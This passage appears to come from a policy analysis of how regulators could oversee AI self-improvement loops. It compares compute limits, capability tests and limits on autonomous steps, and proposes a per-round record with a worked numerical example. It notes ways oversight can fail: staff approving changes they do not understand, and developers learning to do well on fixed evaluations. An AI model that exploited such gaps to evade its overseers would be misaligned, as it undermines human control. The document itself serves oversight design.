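For self-improvement, the measure works best on agents such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, which ran for about two weeks without human engineers. Requiring a person to approve each of its 80 new versions would have interrupted the loop without being much of a burden. However, a company in a hurry could have staff approve changes they do not understand, and each approval would still restart the count.

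### What a combined rule would record

None of these rules catches all the measured cases:

| Case | MIRI's compute limits | Twofold research speed-up | Bill's research trait | Limit on autonomous steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero's reinforcement learning | About at the limit | Not by itself | Unclear | Only if practice answers count |
| R1's 32-billion-parameter student | Below monitoring | Not by itself | Unclear | No |
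| Darwin Gödel Machine | No training to count | Not by itself | Probably | Yes, unless people approve each version |
| AlphaEvolve's kernel | No training to count | Not by itself | Probably | Depends on how often people step in |

A rule could combine them by using compute to decide who must keep records and capability tests to decide what happens next. For each round of improvement, a developer would record:

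- the training compute of the starting model
- the compute used to generate training data, including rejected samples, and to run any teacher
- the compute used to train on that data
- the compute used by agents for experiments and scaffold searches
- scores before and after the round, on tests the developer has not seen and with a fixed amount of inference
- the longest period that agents worked without human approval.

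The compute entries and the scores together give the capability gained per unit of compute. This figure separates loops that look identical in a compute total. Suppose two developers each start from a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and use 10^23 FLOP per round, of which 9.5 × 10^22 goes on generating data and 5 × 10^21 on training. The first round gains 0.3 OOMs of effective training compute in both. In loop A each later round gains 0.6 times as much as the one before, while in loop B every round gains the same:

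| Round | Total compute used, both loops | CEG so far, loop A | CEG so far, loop B | Latest gain, loop A | Latest gain, loop B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × 10^23 FLOP | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.30 OOMs | 0.30 OOMs |
| 2 | 2 × 10^23 FLOP | 3.0 | 4.0 | 0.18 OOMs | 0.30 OOMs |
| 3 | 3 × 10^23 FLOP | 3.9 | 7.9 | 0.11 OOMs | 0.30 OOMs |
| 5 | 5 × 10^23 FLOP | 4.9 | 32 | 0.04 OOMs | 0.30 OOMs |

If only the training step counts, neither loop would reach the MIRI draft's monitoring level in any round. A company-wide total would be the same for both. A regulator could see from the record that the gain per unit is falling in loop A but not in loop B, and could order an independent evaluation when the gain per unit has not fallen over several rounds.

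The difference between the loops would be hard to see early, because after two rounds it is only a factor of 1.3, while Ho and Berg's estimates for reasoning models ranged from 1 to 100. A regulator might do better to compare raw scores on a fixed set of tests, and convert them to a CEG only when several plain models are available as a baseline. Developers could learn to do well on the chosen tests, so the regulator would have to replace them regularly and include open-ended tasks, for which METR has the least evidence.

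Such a record would also be commercially sensitive. Anthropic described its redactions to METR's assessment as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", and a table of which techniques give the most capability per FLOP is that kind of information. Developers would probably have to file the record confidentially with a regulator or a resident evaluator, who could publish whether a loop was slowing down without revealing how it worked.
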